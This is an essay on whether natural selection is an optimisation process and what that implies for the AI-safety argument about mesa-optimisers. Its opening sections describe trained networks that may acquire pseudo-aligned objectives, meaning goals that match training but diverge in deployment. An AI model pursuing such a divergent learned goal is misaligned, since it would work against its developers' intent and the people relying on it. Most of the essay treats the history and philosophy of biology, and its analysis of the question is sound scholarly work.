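# Does natural selection produce optimisers? Elimination, optimisation and the debate on mesa-optimisation

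## Selection, optimisers and the argument in outline

Natural selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because inherited differences among its members affect how well they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced the theory in 1858, and biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether selection is a kind of optimisation. Some think it gradually improves how well living things fit their surroundings, much as an engineer improves a design. Others think it only eliminates the members of a population that fit worst, which they don't consider optimisation.

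The disagreement now matters outside biology. Some researchers in AI safety worry that a trained system might pursue a goal other than the one its makers trained it for. Their standard example is that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans, who use contraception. If selection does not optimise, or gives no reason to expect creatures that pursue goals, the example may no longer support the worry. We can call this the elimination argument.

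### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's reasoning to three principles, which are the usual statement of what selection needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* says that the members of a population must differ in body or behaviour (variation), that the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differing reproduction), and that parents and offspring must be alike in what they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Lewontin's 1978 version, which is easier to picture, requires offspring to inherit traits, rather than fitness, from their parents.

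Darwin's own example was the wolf. Some wolves have longer legs than others, run faster, catch more prey and so starve less often. They raise more young, which inherit their long legs. Suppose that ten wolves in a population of a hundred have long legs, that each of these leaves on average 1.2 surviving offspring while each of the others leaves 1.0, and that offspring are always the same type as their parents. (A type's fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring per member in a given environment.) The next generation then has twelve long-legged wolves and ninety others, so the long-legged share has risen from 10 per cent to just under 12. After about twelve generations the two types are equally common. In this example the number of short-legged wolves stays the same while their share falls. Real populations cannot grow like that for long, because food runs short and predators and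 disease kill many animals. Darwin called the resulting competition the struggle for existence, and it soon reduces the number of any type whose share is falling.

The process stops if any one of the conditions is missing. If all the wolves have the same legs, there are no differences to select between. If cubs do not take after their parents, each generation starts from where the last one started. If leg length makes no difference to breeding, the shares of wolves with longer and shorter legs change only by chance. Where all three conditions hold for a long time, each round of selection builds on the result of the previous one. This is called cumulative selection. Darwin used it to explain the eye, which in his account began as a patch of light-sensitive tissue and improved over a great many rounds.

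Lewontin's three conditions have exceptions. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that a population of wolves might not change even if long legs went with many offspring and parents on average resembled their young. The long-legged wolves with large litters might have cubs unlike themselves, while those whose cubs do resemble them have few. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith described a population that evolves although its two variants leave equally many offspring on average, because one breeds twice as fast. Many authors still start from Lewontin's conditions.

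The word "selection" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "focused" from a "capacious" usage. In the focused usage, selection is only the sorting step, in which some variants breed more than others. Someone who denies that selection creates anything may have this usage in mind. The capacious usage covers a full cycle of Darwin's process, including variation and inheritance, and is the one Lewontin's conditions describe. Someone who credits selection with the eye means many repetitions of this cycle.

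### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose outputs depend on adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, its designers choose a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss most. The new weights are w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises most steeply) and η is a small step size. With a single weight and the loss (w − 3)², training that starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6, then to 1.08, and on towards 3, where the loss is zero. Real networks have far more weights, and are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, in which, as *Adaptation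 by Cumulative Selection* (2026) explains, each step estimates the gradient from a random portion of the training data. Language models learn to predict the next word in this way. Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of the wanted output, and makes rewarded outputs more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. In both cases, no programmer writes down how the finished network is to do its task.

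### Three things called optimisation

People who disagree about whether evolution "optimises" often mean different things by the word. It may refer to a process that reliably moves something towards higher values of some measure, whether or not the measure is written down. Gradient descent fits this description, and so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, if depth is the measure. The essay *The ground of optimization* takes a similarly broad view. It treats what does the optimising and what is optimised as one system, and looks for a tendency of that system to move towards a predictable set of states.

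An optimised product is something that an optimisation process has shaped, whether or not it searches for or steers anything itself. An optimiser in the strict sense searches internally through a range of options for those that score high on an objective it also represents internally.

The bottle cap became the stock example of a product that is not an optimiser. In *bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan wanted a way to tell from a program's code whether the program was doing optimisation, so that nobody would deploy a hidden optimiser by accident. Filan had no satisfactory definition of optimisation to offer, but thought that one would have to refer to the algorithm a system runs, and not just to its results. Suppose a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap would then count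 as an optimiser, because it keeps far more water in the bottle than there would be without it, yet it is only a rigid object, and its designer did the optimising. Filan, who credits this example to the researcher Abram Demski, added that the same definition absurdly makes Filan's liver an optimiser of Filan's bank balance, since Filan would earn no money without a working liver.

A thermostat is a harder case. It has a sensor, a way to act on the room and a rule connecting the two, and it restores the temperature whenever a window lets in the cold. The essay *Selection vs Control* notes that actual thermostats even represent their target temperature explicitly. Together, the thermostat and the room form a modest optimisation process. The thermostat is also an optimised product, because engineers designed it. But it applies its rule without searching through possible heating settings for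 the best one. The essay groups plants with thermostats, as something like very complex ones with no visible target inside them. It also includes most guided missiles, since a missile can track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by formula.

A chess program considers many moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and plays the move that scores best. This explicit search makes it an optimiser in the strict sense, as well as a product of its programmers' efforts. In a real game it can play only one move at a time and cannot take it back, so from outside it resembles the thermostat, which must steer well along a single path. *Selection vs Control* describes the program as a controller with a search inside, and presents this design as the best known way to build very powerful controllers. Its author suspects, though, that things begin to look like agents somewhere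 before that stage.

### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

The strict sense of "optimiser" is the one given in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper from which most of the later AI discussion takes its terms. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal workings and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. The paper illustrates this with Filan's bottle cap, and adds that a network that classifies images is a product of optimisation but generally does not perform any itself.

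Hubinger and colleagues count a learning algorithm such as gradient descent as an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds also works by searching, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them, they call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that they gloss as "below" and set against "meta". The base objective is the criterion the base optimiser uses to choose between networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimiser uses to choose between its own outputs. The mesa-optimiser is the network itself, running a search algorithm, and they warn against imagining it as a small agent inside the network.

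Programmers specify the base objective, or try to, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training. The paper illustrates the danger with a program that learns to walk through mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. The two would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably on other data.

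To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and follow rules of thumb that selection has already filtered. Human brains, however, also run goal-directed optimisation, which lets people do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers. People do not generally care how common their alleles (gene variants) are in the population, and some decide to have no children. So evolution is the base optimiser, brains are the mesa-optimisers, and their objectives differ.

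In a 2019 footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that they do not expect the example of human evolution to survive intense scrutiny. They call it "an evocative analogy" and, in brackets, to some extent an existence proof, but their more careful arguments about the conditions under which mesa-optimisers arise do not depend on it. Later summaries have often dropped this reservation. The reference page on mesa-optimisation at LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate has taken place, presents the example as a short deduction: natural selection is an optimisation process for reproductive fitness, it produced humans, humans are optimisers, and therefore humans are mesa-optimisers of natural selection. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces mesa-optimisers with the example, and adds the taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors to find scarce nutrition and now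 makes people overweight.

The idea of mesa-optimisation is older than the term. According to LessWrong, Wei Dai described something similar in a message to a mailing list in 2003, and earlier names for it were "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to drop "daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made people picture something too much like a person.

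### The elimination argument

Set out in full, the argument against using evolution in this way has seven claims.

1. Natural selection only removes the poorly fitted.
2. It improves no particular organism.
3. Populations adapt through the variety of their members, and not through one best type.
4. Selection maximises nothing.
5. Selection therefore gives no reason to expect organisms that are themselves optimisers.
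6. Training a neural network resembles natural selection.
7. Evolution therefore gives no reason to expect mesa-optimisers in trained networks.

Claims 1 to 4 are about biology. A wolf that selection "favours" keeps the legs it was born with, but the proportion of such wolves changes in later generations. Claim 5 is the inference that if selection only eliminates failures, an organism only has to avoid failing, and simple rules of thumb might be enough for that. Claim 6 extends this inference to machines, and without it the first five claims would not apply to neural networks.

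The whole chain is a reconstruction and should not be credited to any one author. Different people defend its parts, and they do not always agree. *evolution is probably not what you think it is*, an essay on LessWrong, comes close to claim 1 in suggesting that many human values may have lasted simply because they did not hinder survival enough to disappear. *the evolution argument sucks*, another LessWrong essay, makes a point close to claim 2, that evolution produces a phenotype (a general pattern of traits), whereas a training run produces an actual AI. As for variety, Darwin himself used selection to explain why some plant species keep two or three forms of flower rather than one.

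The view that selection maximises nothing has the most respectable support. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, reports that the idea of selection as fitness maximisation "gets a bad press in population genetics", although biologists in other fields still widely hold that organisms behave as if trying to maximise their fitness. Two essays from the AI debate argue along similar lines. *Evolution is an observation, not a process* denies that evolution exerts any optimisation pressure, and *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as "optimisers"* objects that evolution has neither the explicitly represented objective that the 2019 definition requires nor a fixed target. Both authors conceded some points when readers replied.

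Two other works support claim 6. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a general law, due to Steven Frank, under which gradient descent and natural selection have the same basic mathematical structure. But it also calls a famous theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher "an ascent theorem" and holds that selection implicitly computes fitness gradients, and both views count against claim 4.

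Other writers come close to claim 7 by rejecting claim 6. *the evolution argument sucks* mentions only for completeness that nobody trains AI systems by evolution, and puts more weight on the difference between a phenotype and an actual AI. It also argues that direct evidence about trained systems is now so much better than any broad analogy that the evidence should take precedence. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes a narrower use of the example, the prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly outrun whatever kept its goals in line. *evolution is probably not what you think it is* also insists that training is fundamentally unlike evolution, but finds this worrying because AI systems will not have gone through the long filtering that made people cooperative. Rejecting the analogy does not commit anyone to all of claim 7. *the evolution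 argument sucks* accepts that a process which selects things by some criterion can produce a thing with goals other than meeting that criterion, but thinks the example of evolution can support little more than that.

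## Selection as the removal of the poorly fitted

Claim 1 of the elimination argument, that natural selection only removes the poorly fitted, goes back to Wallace, one of the theory's two founders. In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, he complained that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding the term "natural selection". Critics such as the philosopher Paul Janet thought that selection requires someone to do the selecting, as a breeder selects cattle. Wallace proposed using the philosopher Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. He thought it stated the facts plainly, whereas "natural selection" was a metaphor, and a slightly inaccurate one, because nature does less to pick out special variations than to "exterminate the most unfavourable ones".

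Wallace also noticed that Darwin used "natural selection" to mean both the preservation of good variations and rejection of bad ones, and the change that this produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between focused and capacious usage. Wallace thought that the sorting mostly removes things, but still expected repeated sorting to achieve a great deal. He urged Darwin to stop writing as though useful variations were rare, arguing that every part of every species was always varying and that favourable variations were "always ready when wanted".

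Darwin replied three days later, in a letter available online from the Darwin Correspondence Project. He liked Spencer's phrase but objected that it could not be used as a noun governing a verb, and he still saw some advantage in a term that linked nature's selection with the breeder's. He called the criticism about the two senses "new to me and unanswerable". He thought Wallace went too far on variation, and he did not respond to the remark about extermination. In the fifth edition of the *Origin of Species* (1869), Darwin added Spencer's phrase to the heading of the chapter on natural selection and to thirteen places in the text. It was an odd phrase for Wallace to recommend, since "fittest" suggests that only the best survive.

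In *Elimination and Selection* (1888), C. Lloyd Morgan, a professor in Bristol, took up the remark that Darwin had passed over. A breeder who wants to keep up the standard of a herd can breed from the best cattle or get rid of the unsatisfactory ones. Morgan called the first method "selection" and the second "elimination". Selection keeps the favourable variations and may drop the neutral ones along with the bad, while elimination drops only the bad. Morgan used this difference to answer the biologist George Romanes, who had objected that many of the features by which naturalists tell related species apart have no use, and that natural selection could therefore have had nothing to do with them. If nature works mostly by elimination, some useless features should persist, because nothing weeds them out.

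Morgan anticipated the question of how a process that only discards failures could lead to any advance. He answered that variation never stops, and that once the unfavourable variations have gone, the remaining mixture of neutral and favourable ones has a higher average than the original population. Not every death contributes to this. Morgan counted the winter of 1854–5, which killed four-fifths of the birds in Darwin's grounds, as elimination because less hardy creatures die first in the cold. A whale that swallows thousands of young fish eliminates nothing in Morgan's sense, because it destroys good and bad alike.

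Even Morgan accepted that selection sometimes works by choosing the best rather than eliminating the worst, as when an insect visits the brightest flowers or a female bird accepts the finest singer. He thought such choices need a mind, or at least an instinct, and so are much rarer than elimination. *Natural Selection and Elimination*, the short version he published in *Nature* that August, calls elimination "by far the more potent of the two".

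The biologist Ernst Mayr revived the distinction in *What Makes Biology Unique?* (2004), apparently without knowing of Morgan, since he wrote that nobody had remarked on the different consequences of the two processes. According to Mayr, Darwin borrowed the word "selection" from breeders but overlooked their other method, culling, in which they remove only the truly inferior animals and breed from all the rest. Both processes occur in nature. Only the best survive a harsh year, while a mild year kills only the worst and leaves a large, varied pool of survivors on which chance and mate choice can then act. Mayr thought this explained the peacock's cumbersome tail, which would never have counted among the best for survival but was not bad enough to be eliminated. He added that Spencer should have written "survival of the fitter" rather than "survival of the fittest".

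Mayr, too, accepted that there is some selection of the best. He called competition for mates genuine selection and wondered whether reproductive success might matter more than survival in some higher organisms. It is also easy to mix the description of selection as keeping the best with the description of it as removing the worst. In the interview *What Evolution Is* (1999), Mayr says that "only the most successful will remain", and then sums the idea up as "Variation and elimination".

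Selection can also happen without removing anything. In the earlier wolf example, the share of long-legged wolves rose although neither type shrank in number. Claim 1 is therefore too strong. A weaker version, that selection works mostly by elimination, may well be true and might be enough for the elimination argument.

### Den Boer's mechanism

The Dutch ecologist P. J. den Boer made the most detailed case for the weaker version. In *Viability Evolution* (2003), a technical report on computer programs that imitate evolution, Mattiussi and Floreano write that biologists neglect the difference between selection and elimination, but name den Boer as a notable exception. His slogan was the "non-survival of the non-fit", and in 1999 he explained how it happens.

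An animal's surroundings differ from place to place and keep changing, so it faces a series of different tests during its life. A beetle that tolerates frost badly will die in a hard winter, but it may live out its life if the winters are mild. A beetle without that weakness may still be eaten by a bird. Each generation therefore loses some unfit members and some unlucky ones, and all the others breed, whatever their qualities. In this account, a fit animal is just one that has survived and reproduced, whereas "unfit" covers many failings in different circumstances.

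Den Boer then makes a concession. After many generations, hundreds or even thousands, the properties that predominate among the survivors may add up to something that looks like an overall survival of the fittest. He grants that this long-run result was what Darwin wanted to explain. (His better-known idea of the "spreading of risk" concerns what variety does for a whole population.)

The concession implies a difference in fitness, because a property can come to predominate in this way only if its bearers survive slightly more often than the others, generation after generation. Fitness in the usual sense concerns how a type does on average, so an animal killed by a falling branch is not thereby unfit, and its type may still do better than others. Den Boer is right that this difference shows little in a single generation, but we can calculate how long the trend takes to show.

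### How much slower elimination is

Removing some members of a group is the same thing as keeping the rest, as Mattiussi and Floreano point out. Breeders have a formula that applies wherever the line between the two falls. It separates what happens within a generation from what passes to the next, a separation that the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold insisted on in a 1983 paper that Svensson (2023) discusses. Selection acts on the animals as they are, whatever the causes of their differences, but the response to it depends on genetic variation. The breeder's equation is

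R = h² × S.

S is the selection differential, which is how far the average of the animals that breed exceeds that of the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the fraction of this advantage that reappears in the offspring, and R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a herd averages 500 kg, the animals that breed average 520 kg and the heritability is 0.3, the calves will average 506 kg as adults.

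For a trait that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the worst tenth of the population lies on average 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of a normal population lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Removing the worst tenth raises the mean of the remaining nine-tenths by a ninth of that amount, or 0.195 standard deviations. If heritability is again 0.3, the next generation's mean rises by 0.3 × 0.195, or about 0.06. If only the best tenth breeds, the parents' mean is 1.755 above the original mean, and the offspring's mean rises by about 0.53.

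Culling the worst tenth is thus nine times slower here than breeding from the best tenth, but it moves the population in the same direction. Shifting the mean by three standard deviations takes about 51 generations by culling and 6 by breeding from the best. Although 51 generations is a long time for a cattle breeder, it is very short compared with the history of a species.

These figures assume that the variation stays the same throughout, which favours the stricter method. Removing the worst tenth leaves 71 per cent of the original variance (the square of the standard deviation), while keeping only the best tenth leaves 17 per cent. Breeding and mutation restore part of this loss, but a population that breeds only from its best tenth uses up its variation sooner, so its lead over many generations is smaller than ninefold. Mayr was right that elimination leaves much more variation for later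 selection.

Luck slows elimination further. Suppose, in den Boer's manner, that only half of the worst tenth meet the conditions that would kill them, and that accidents kill some of the remaining animals. The accidents do not change the expected average, because they kill regardless of quality. But the poor animals that escape the fatal conditions hold the average down, so its rise per generation falls by about half. If only one in ten of the worst tenth meets those conditions, the rise is about an eleventh of what it would be if all of them died.

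| Which animals breed | Selection differential | Rise in the mean per generation | Generations to rise by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best tenth | 1.755 | 0.53 | 6 |
| All but the worst tenth | 0.195 | 0.059 | 51 |
| All but half of the worst tenth | 0.092 | 0.028 | 108 |
| All but one in ten of the worst tenth | 0.018 | 0.005 | 564 |

The last two rows agree well with den Boer's "hundreds", and an even rarer test would raise the number into the thousands. His description and the usual theory therefore predict the same thing.

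Random deaths also affect the mean in small populations, because they do not fall quite evenly. The resulting error in the mean is typically about the square root of h²/N, where N is the number of breeding animals. With a hundred of them it is about 0.055 in each generation, nearly as much as the 0.059 that comes from culling the worst tenth, so an observer could hardly tell the two apart after one generation. But the errors go up as often as down and partly cancel out. After 51 generations they typically amount to about 0.4, while the effect of culling has grown to 3. Where the test is so rare that the mean gains only 0.005 per generation, chance can hide the trend for far longer.

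In all these calculations, the survivors' offspring replace the individuals removed, and without reproduction, removal achieves little. A population of 10,000 that lost a tenth of its members in each of 51 rounds without breeding would end with 46. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has nevertheless proposed that selection can work through survival alone. As *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* describes the idea, things that could last for ever and do not reproduce pick up changes that make them more or less likely to persist, and those with helpful changes outlast the others. Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", and it is the only case here in which selection does nothing but remove things.

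### Fixed and relative bars

So far we have assumed that selection always removes the worst tenth. Whether that is realistic depends on what an organism has to do to survive. Darwin's examples of the struggle for existence, quoted by Mattiussi and Floreano, include two dogs competing for the same food in a famine and a plant struggling against drought on the edge of a desert. The plant faces an absolute test, since its survival does not depend on how well other plants resist drought, while the dogs face a relative test, since the one that competes better gets the food.

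Biologists call the corresponding kinds of selection hard and soft. Frozen Evolution's *All types of selection can exist in two basic forms* illustrates hard selection with the removal of every animal that weighs less than 30 kg, and soft selection with the removal of the lightest quarter, whatever they weigh. Suppose a herd averages 35 kg, with a standard deviation of 5 kg and a heritability of 0.3. Removing every animal under 30 kg at first eliminates 16 per cent of the herd and raises the average by 0.43 kg in a generation. Once the average reaches 45 kg, only about one animal in 740 weighs less than 30 kg, and the gain is less than 7 grams. Removing the lightest quarter adds 0.64 kg in every generation, at either average, for as long as the heritable variation lasts and extra weight brings no other disadvantage.

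Under a fixed standard, improvement nearly stops once almost every organism meets it, and selection then mainly removes the poor variants that mutation keeps producing. This makes the elimination argument plausible, because an organism that meets the standard gains nothing by exceeding it. If the standard is instead relative to other organisms, removal never stops, because some organisms always rank lowest.

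Morgan saw this in 1888. He could find no reason why neutral variations should disappear, "except in so far as" the struggle for existence made them "relatively unfavourable", and he expected this to happen more and more the longer and keener the struggle became. The wolves show how it works. Suppose that their territory can feed only a hundred, ninety of them short-legged and ten long-legged to begin with. *Noncovarying storage effect*, a paper on selection under random fluctuations, gives the formula for soft selection of this kind. Each parent leaves

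W × K / (n₁ + (1 + s) n₂)

offspring. Here K is the number of places, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of the ordinary and the improved type, s is the improved type's advantage, and W is 1 for the ordinary type and 1 + s for the improved one. With K = 100 and s = 0.2, a short-legged wolf at first leaves 100/102, or 0.98, offspring. When half of the wolves have long legs it leaves 0.91, and when nearly all of them do it leaves 0.83. The short-legged wolf is as good a hunter as its ancestors were, but its legs have changed from a neutral trait into a failing.

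The line between absolute and relative tests is less clear when animals never confront one another. Mattiussi and Floreano treat a shortage of food as an absolute test, so long as nobody compares the animals directly. Yet a population of better foragers leaves less food for each animal to find. The standard for survival therefore rises as the population improves, which is what matters for whether improvement continues. *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics* describes selection in general as a rule that deletes whatever fails a criterion in a given environment. This rule appears to set a fixed standard, but it also covers rising standards once the environment includes the competitors.

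Real populations undergo both hard and soft selection. *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection* (Bell, Kovach and colleagues, 2021) defines hard selection as selection in which an individual's fitness does not depend on the make-up of the population. Hard selection can shrink a population considerably because the individuals that fail are not replaced, whereas under soft selection better competitors take their place. Bell and colleagues conclude that selection may often have a negligible effect on population growth, so a stable population does not show that selection has stopped.

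Soft selection needs more candidates than places. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* describes a simulated fish population with limited spawning places, and compares cases with about 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 young adults per place. At 1.0, every fish gets a place, and the trait that helps fish compete should not evolve. At 1.4, two fish in every seven get no place. Random deaths can therefore also weaken selection by reducing competition. If a flood killed two-sevenths of the fish before they spawned, regardless of quality, the ratio would fall from 1.4 to 1.0 and no competition would remain. Morgan nevertheless thought competition was by far the most important form of elimination, because organisms produce many more young than there is room for.

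Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014), in *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, tested elimination directly on computer-generated designs such as electronic filters. Their program starts with random designs and limits wide enough to admit them all. Any design within the limits can reproduce, with no preference for the better ones. The program then tightens the limits until at least a set fraction of the designs falls outside, deletes those designs and lets the population grow back. It repeats this cycle until the limits match the user's requirements. The program kept more diversity and found more distinct solutions than standard programs that rank designs and breed from the best. Some of that diversity may come from the extra chances to reproduce that the program gives small families of designs, rather than from elimination.

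The program never picked out a best design, yet it reached demanding targets that its random starting designs were extremely unlikely to meet. But the limits moved with the population, because each tightening had to exclude a fixed fraction of it. Once the limits matched the targets, they stopped moving, and a design that exceeded the targets had no advantage over one that just met them.

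## Whether selection explains the traits of a single organism

According to Claim 2 of the elimination argument, natural selection improves no particular organism. This is plainly true in one sense, because a wolf that outruns its rivals does not grow longer legs as a result. Some philosophers go further and hold that selection cannot even help to explain why a particular wolf has long legs. They call this the negative view of selection, and its denial the positive view.

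The negative view comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose a school admits to a classroom only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of those children, does, because Sam would read just as well if another rule had kept Sam out. To explain Sam's reading, we would have to mention lessons and practice. According to *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson 2015), Sober wanted to contrast Darwin's theory with earlier ones, especially Lamarck's, in which a species changes because its members change during their lives.

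Sober thought that the same holds in nature, where an organism gets its traits through inheritance, mutation and development. In a 1995 paper he imagined two organisms that reproduce without mating, one with a useful trait and one without it. Only the one with the trait survives to breed, and it has two offspring. Selection explains why one organism left two offspring and the other none. But those two offspring would have had the trait even if the other organism had also bred. If selection had worked strongly against the trait, they would never have been born, rather than being born without it.

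### A trait that needs two mutations

The philosopher Karen Neander replied that this leaves out what happens over several rounds of selection. The school chooses among children who already exist, whereas in nature the survivors of one round are the parents of the next. Selection therefore affects which new variants are likely to appear. A mutation can complete an eye only in an animal that already has the rest of it, and past selection determines how many animals do.

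Suppose a trait needs two mutations, A and B, each of which happens in one birth in a million, and a million animals are born in each generation. If every birth started from the ancestral type, both mutations would have to happen in the same birth. The chance of that is a millionth of a millionth, or one in a trillion, so the pair would appear about once in a million generations.

Now suppose that offspring inherit the mutations and that A alone gives a 10 per cent advantage. A arises about once a generation, but most new copies soon disappear because a single animal can easily die without young. If the number of surviving offspring varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution), a new copy has about an 18 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, so one that succeeds should arrive within about six generations.

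From then on, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 10 per cent per generation. It starts at about one to a million, and it reaches one to one after n generations, where

1.1ⁿ = 1,000,000, so n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) = 13.8 / 0.0953 ≈ 145.

After about 193 generations, 99 per cent of the population carry A. Almost every newborn then needs only B to complete the pair, and B arises about once a generation. A larger population would barely slow the spread of A, because the time a helpful mutation takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the population's size, a standard result given in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Ten times as many animals would add only 24 generations to the 145.

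The first animal with both mutations usually appears before A has finished spreading. About 120 generations after the successful copy of A arises, 9 per cent of the population carry it, but a million carriers have been born in total, and on average one of them also has B. Including the wait for that copy of A to arise, the two mutations first appear together after about 130 generations.

However, comparing 130 generations with a million exaggerates the effect of selection, because the first calculation left out inheritance as well as selection. Suppose offspring inherit A but it makes no difference to survival. Mutation then adds about one carrier per generation, so after t generations there are about t carriers on average. The expected number of pairs by then is about t²/2 divided by a million, which reaches one after about 1,400 generations. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes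 from inheritance, and selection makes the process about ten times faster still.

Selection matters more when a trait needs more steps. If the trait needs three mutations, and each of the first two gives a 10 per cent advantage, all three come together in under 300 generations. If the first two make no difference to survival, this takes tens of thousands of generations. If every birth started from the ancestral type, it would take about a trillion generations.

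These figures fit a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Pablo Razeto-Barry and Ramiro Frick. They grant that selection cannot explain the origin of a trait that arises from a single mutation, but hold that it can explain a sequence of changes that would be extremely unlikely if selection had not spread the earlier ones.

Sober agreed with Neander that adaptations arise through cumulative selection, but they disagreed about whether this answers Sober's question. Neander took Sober to be treating selection as purely negative, like a sieve. *Selection and Multi-Level Causation* (Martínez and Moya, 2011) also describes the negative view as reducing selection to a filter. The philosopher Denis Walsh objected that Neander had misrepresented what the dispute was about. Helgeson agrees that selection is not purely negative but does not find the purely negative view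 in Sober's reasoning. This seems right, since Sober can accept every number above. They show that selection makes it more likely that some animal will be born with both mutations, while Sober asked about one particular animal.

### Could the same animal have been different?

Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states Sober's question as why an organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". To show why the contrast matters, Sober pointed out that a sweet tooth explains why someone orders dessert, but not why the waiter brings cake rather than ice cream. Similarly, whatever helped an animal's ancestors breed helps explain why the animal exists, but may not explain why it has one trait rather than another. Otherwise, as Birch (2012) notes in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, we could explain our opposable thumbs by saying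 that our ancestors benefited from having an appendix.

Part of the later debate concerns what counts as the same individual. Joel Pust noticed that Sober's argument needs an extra assumption, that an organism could not have had different parents. Philosophers call this origin essentialism and associate it with Saul Kripke. Without it, one could say that if selection had favoured short legs, this very wolf would have been born to short-legged parents. Mohan Matthen also challenged Sober, using the example of a sexual species. In his example, different selection would have left a female with a different mate, and her offspring would then have had a different gene. Matthen asked what justifies Sober in calling that offspring a different individual.

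Helgeson replies that Matthen's side also needs an account of identity, to explain why the two offspring are the same individual. In everyday cases we can trace a person back through time. If I had trained harder I might have finished the race, and the imagined runner is me because we share a past up to the moment when I chose how to train. An animal born after selection has taken a different course shares no such past with any actual animal. To show that we cannot just pick any candidate, Helgeson imagines someone who claims that he would have arrived at work at 9.30 if he had died in his sleep, and who then points to a colleague, Charlotte, walking in at that time.

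Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, adds that defenders of the positive view would need more than a good theory of identity. They would also have to show that a change in selection could cause the same animal to be born to different parents. Nobody has done so, and it is hard to see how biology could help, since a biologist can count the long-legged wolves in each generation without deciding which of them might have had different parents.

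Birch therefore grants Sober the assumption about parents and disputes his idea of explanation instead. According to the test Sober relies on, A helps to explain why B happened rather than C only if C would have happened had A been different. Birch imagines being unable to get to Paris from London because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got him to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone. Both causes fail the test, although both clearly help to explain why he is in London rather than Paris.

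Birch thinks Sober's test fails in biology too. Take a dark moth whose parents carried a gene for dark colour, in a place where pale moths always die before breeding. If its parents had been pale, the moth would not have been pale either, because it would never have existed. By Sober's test, the parents' genes would be irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which we imagine the most plausible way the other outcome could have come about and see what would have had to be different. For a particular stick insect to have looked like a leaf, its ancestors would have had to pass through intermediate forms that selection in fact removes. Selection would therefore have had to be different, so it helps explain why the insect looks like a stick.

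Witteveen answers that when we ask why a moth is dark rather than pale, we take for granted that the moth exists. If it exists and has pale parents, it is pale, so the test gives the right answer about the parents' genes. A change in selection, however, can determine whether the moth exists but not its colour. He makes a similar point about Strevens's method, arguing that different selection may be needed for a leaf-like insect to be born, but that the insect is leaf-like because of mutations in its ancestors.

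I think Witteveen's reply succeeds against the moth example, but it makes the negative view less important. Birch worried that, on this view, nobody could explain why a newly hatched chameleon is so well suited to catching insects. But past selection explains why there are animals with tongues suited to this, and inheritance and development explain how this chameleon got its own. Biologists who ask about the chameleon don't usually wonder how the same animal might have had a different tongue. Helgeson suggests that many defenders of the positive view may want to explain why an organism has a trait, without comparing it to the same organism lacking it. If so, they do not contradict Sober.

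Tim Lewens described a case that does depend on biology. Suppose that a trait develops normally only in an animal with enough neighbours that also have it, and that selection maintains the number of such neighbours. A change in selection could then alter the trait in an animal that would have existed anyway. Lewens thought that the negative view still holds for genes, while Brian McLoone took the case to refute the view as Sober and others had stated it. Witteveen classes it as a developmental explanation that happens to involve selection. This looks like a concession, because selection still makes a difference to the same animal. But the case requires a special kind of trait, and it does not show that selection gave the wolf its legs.

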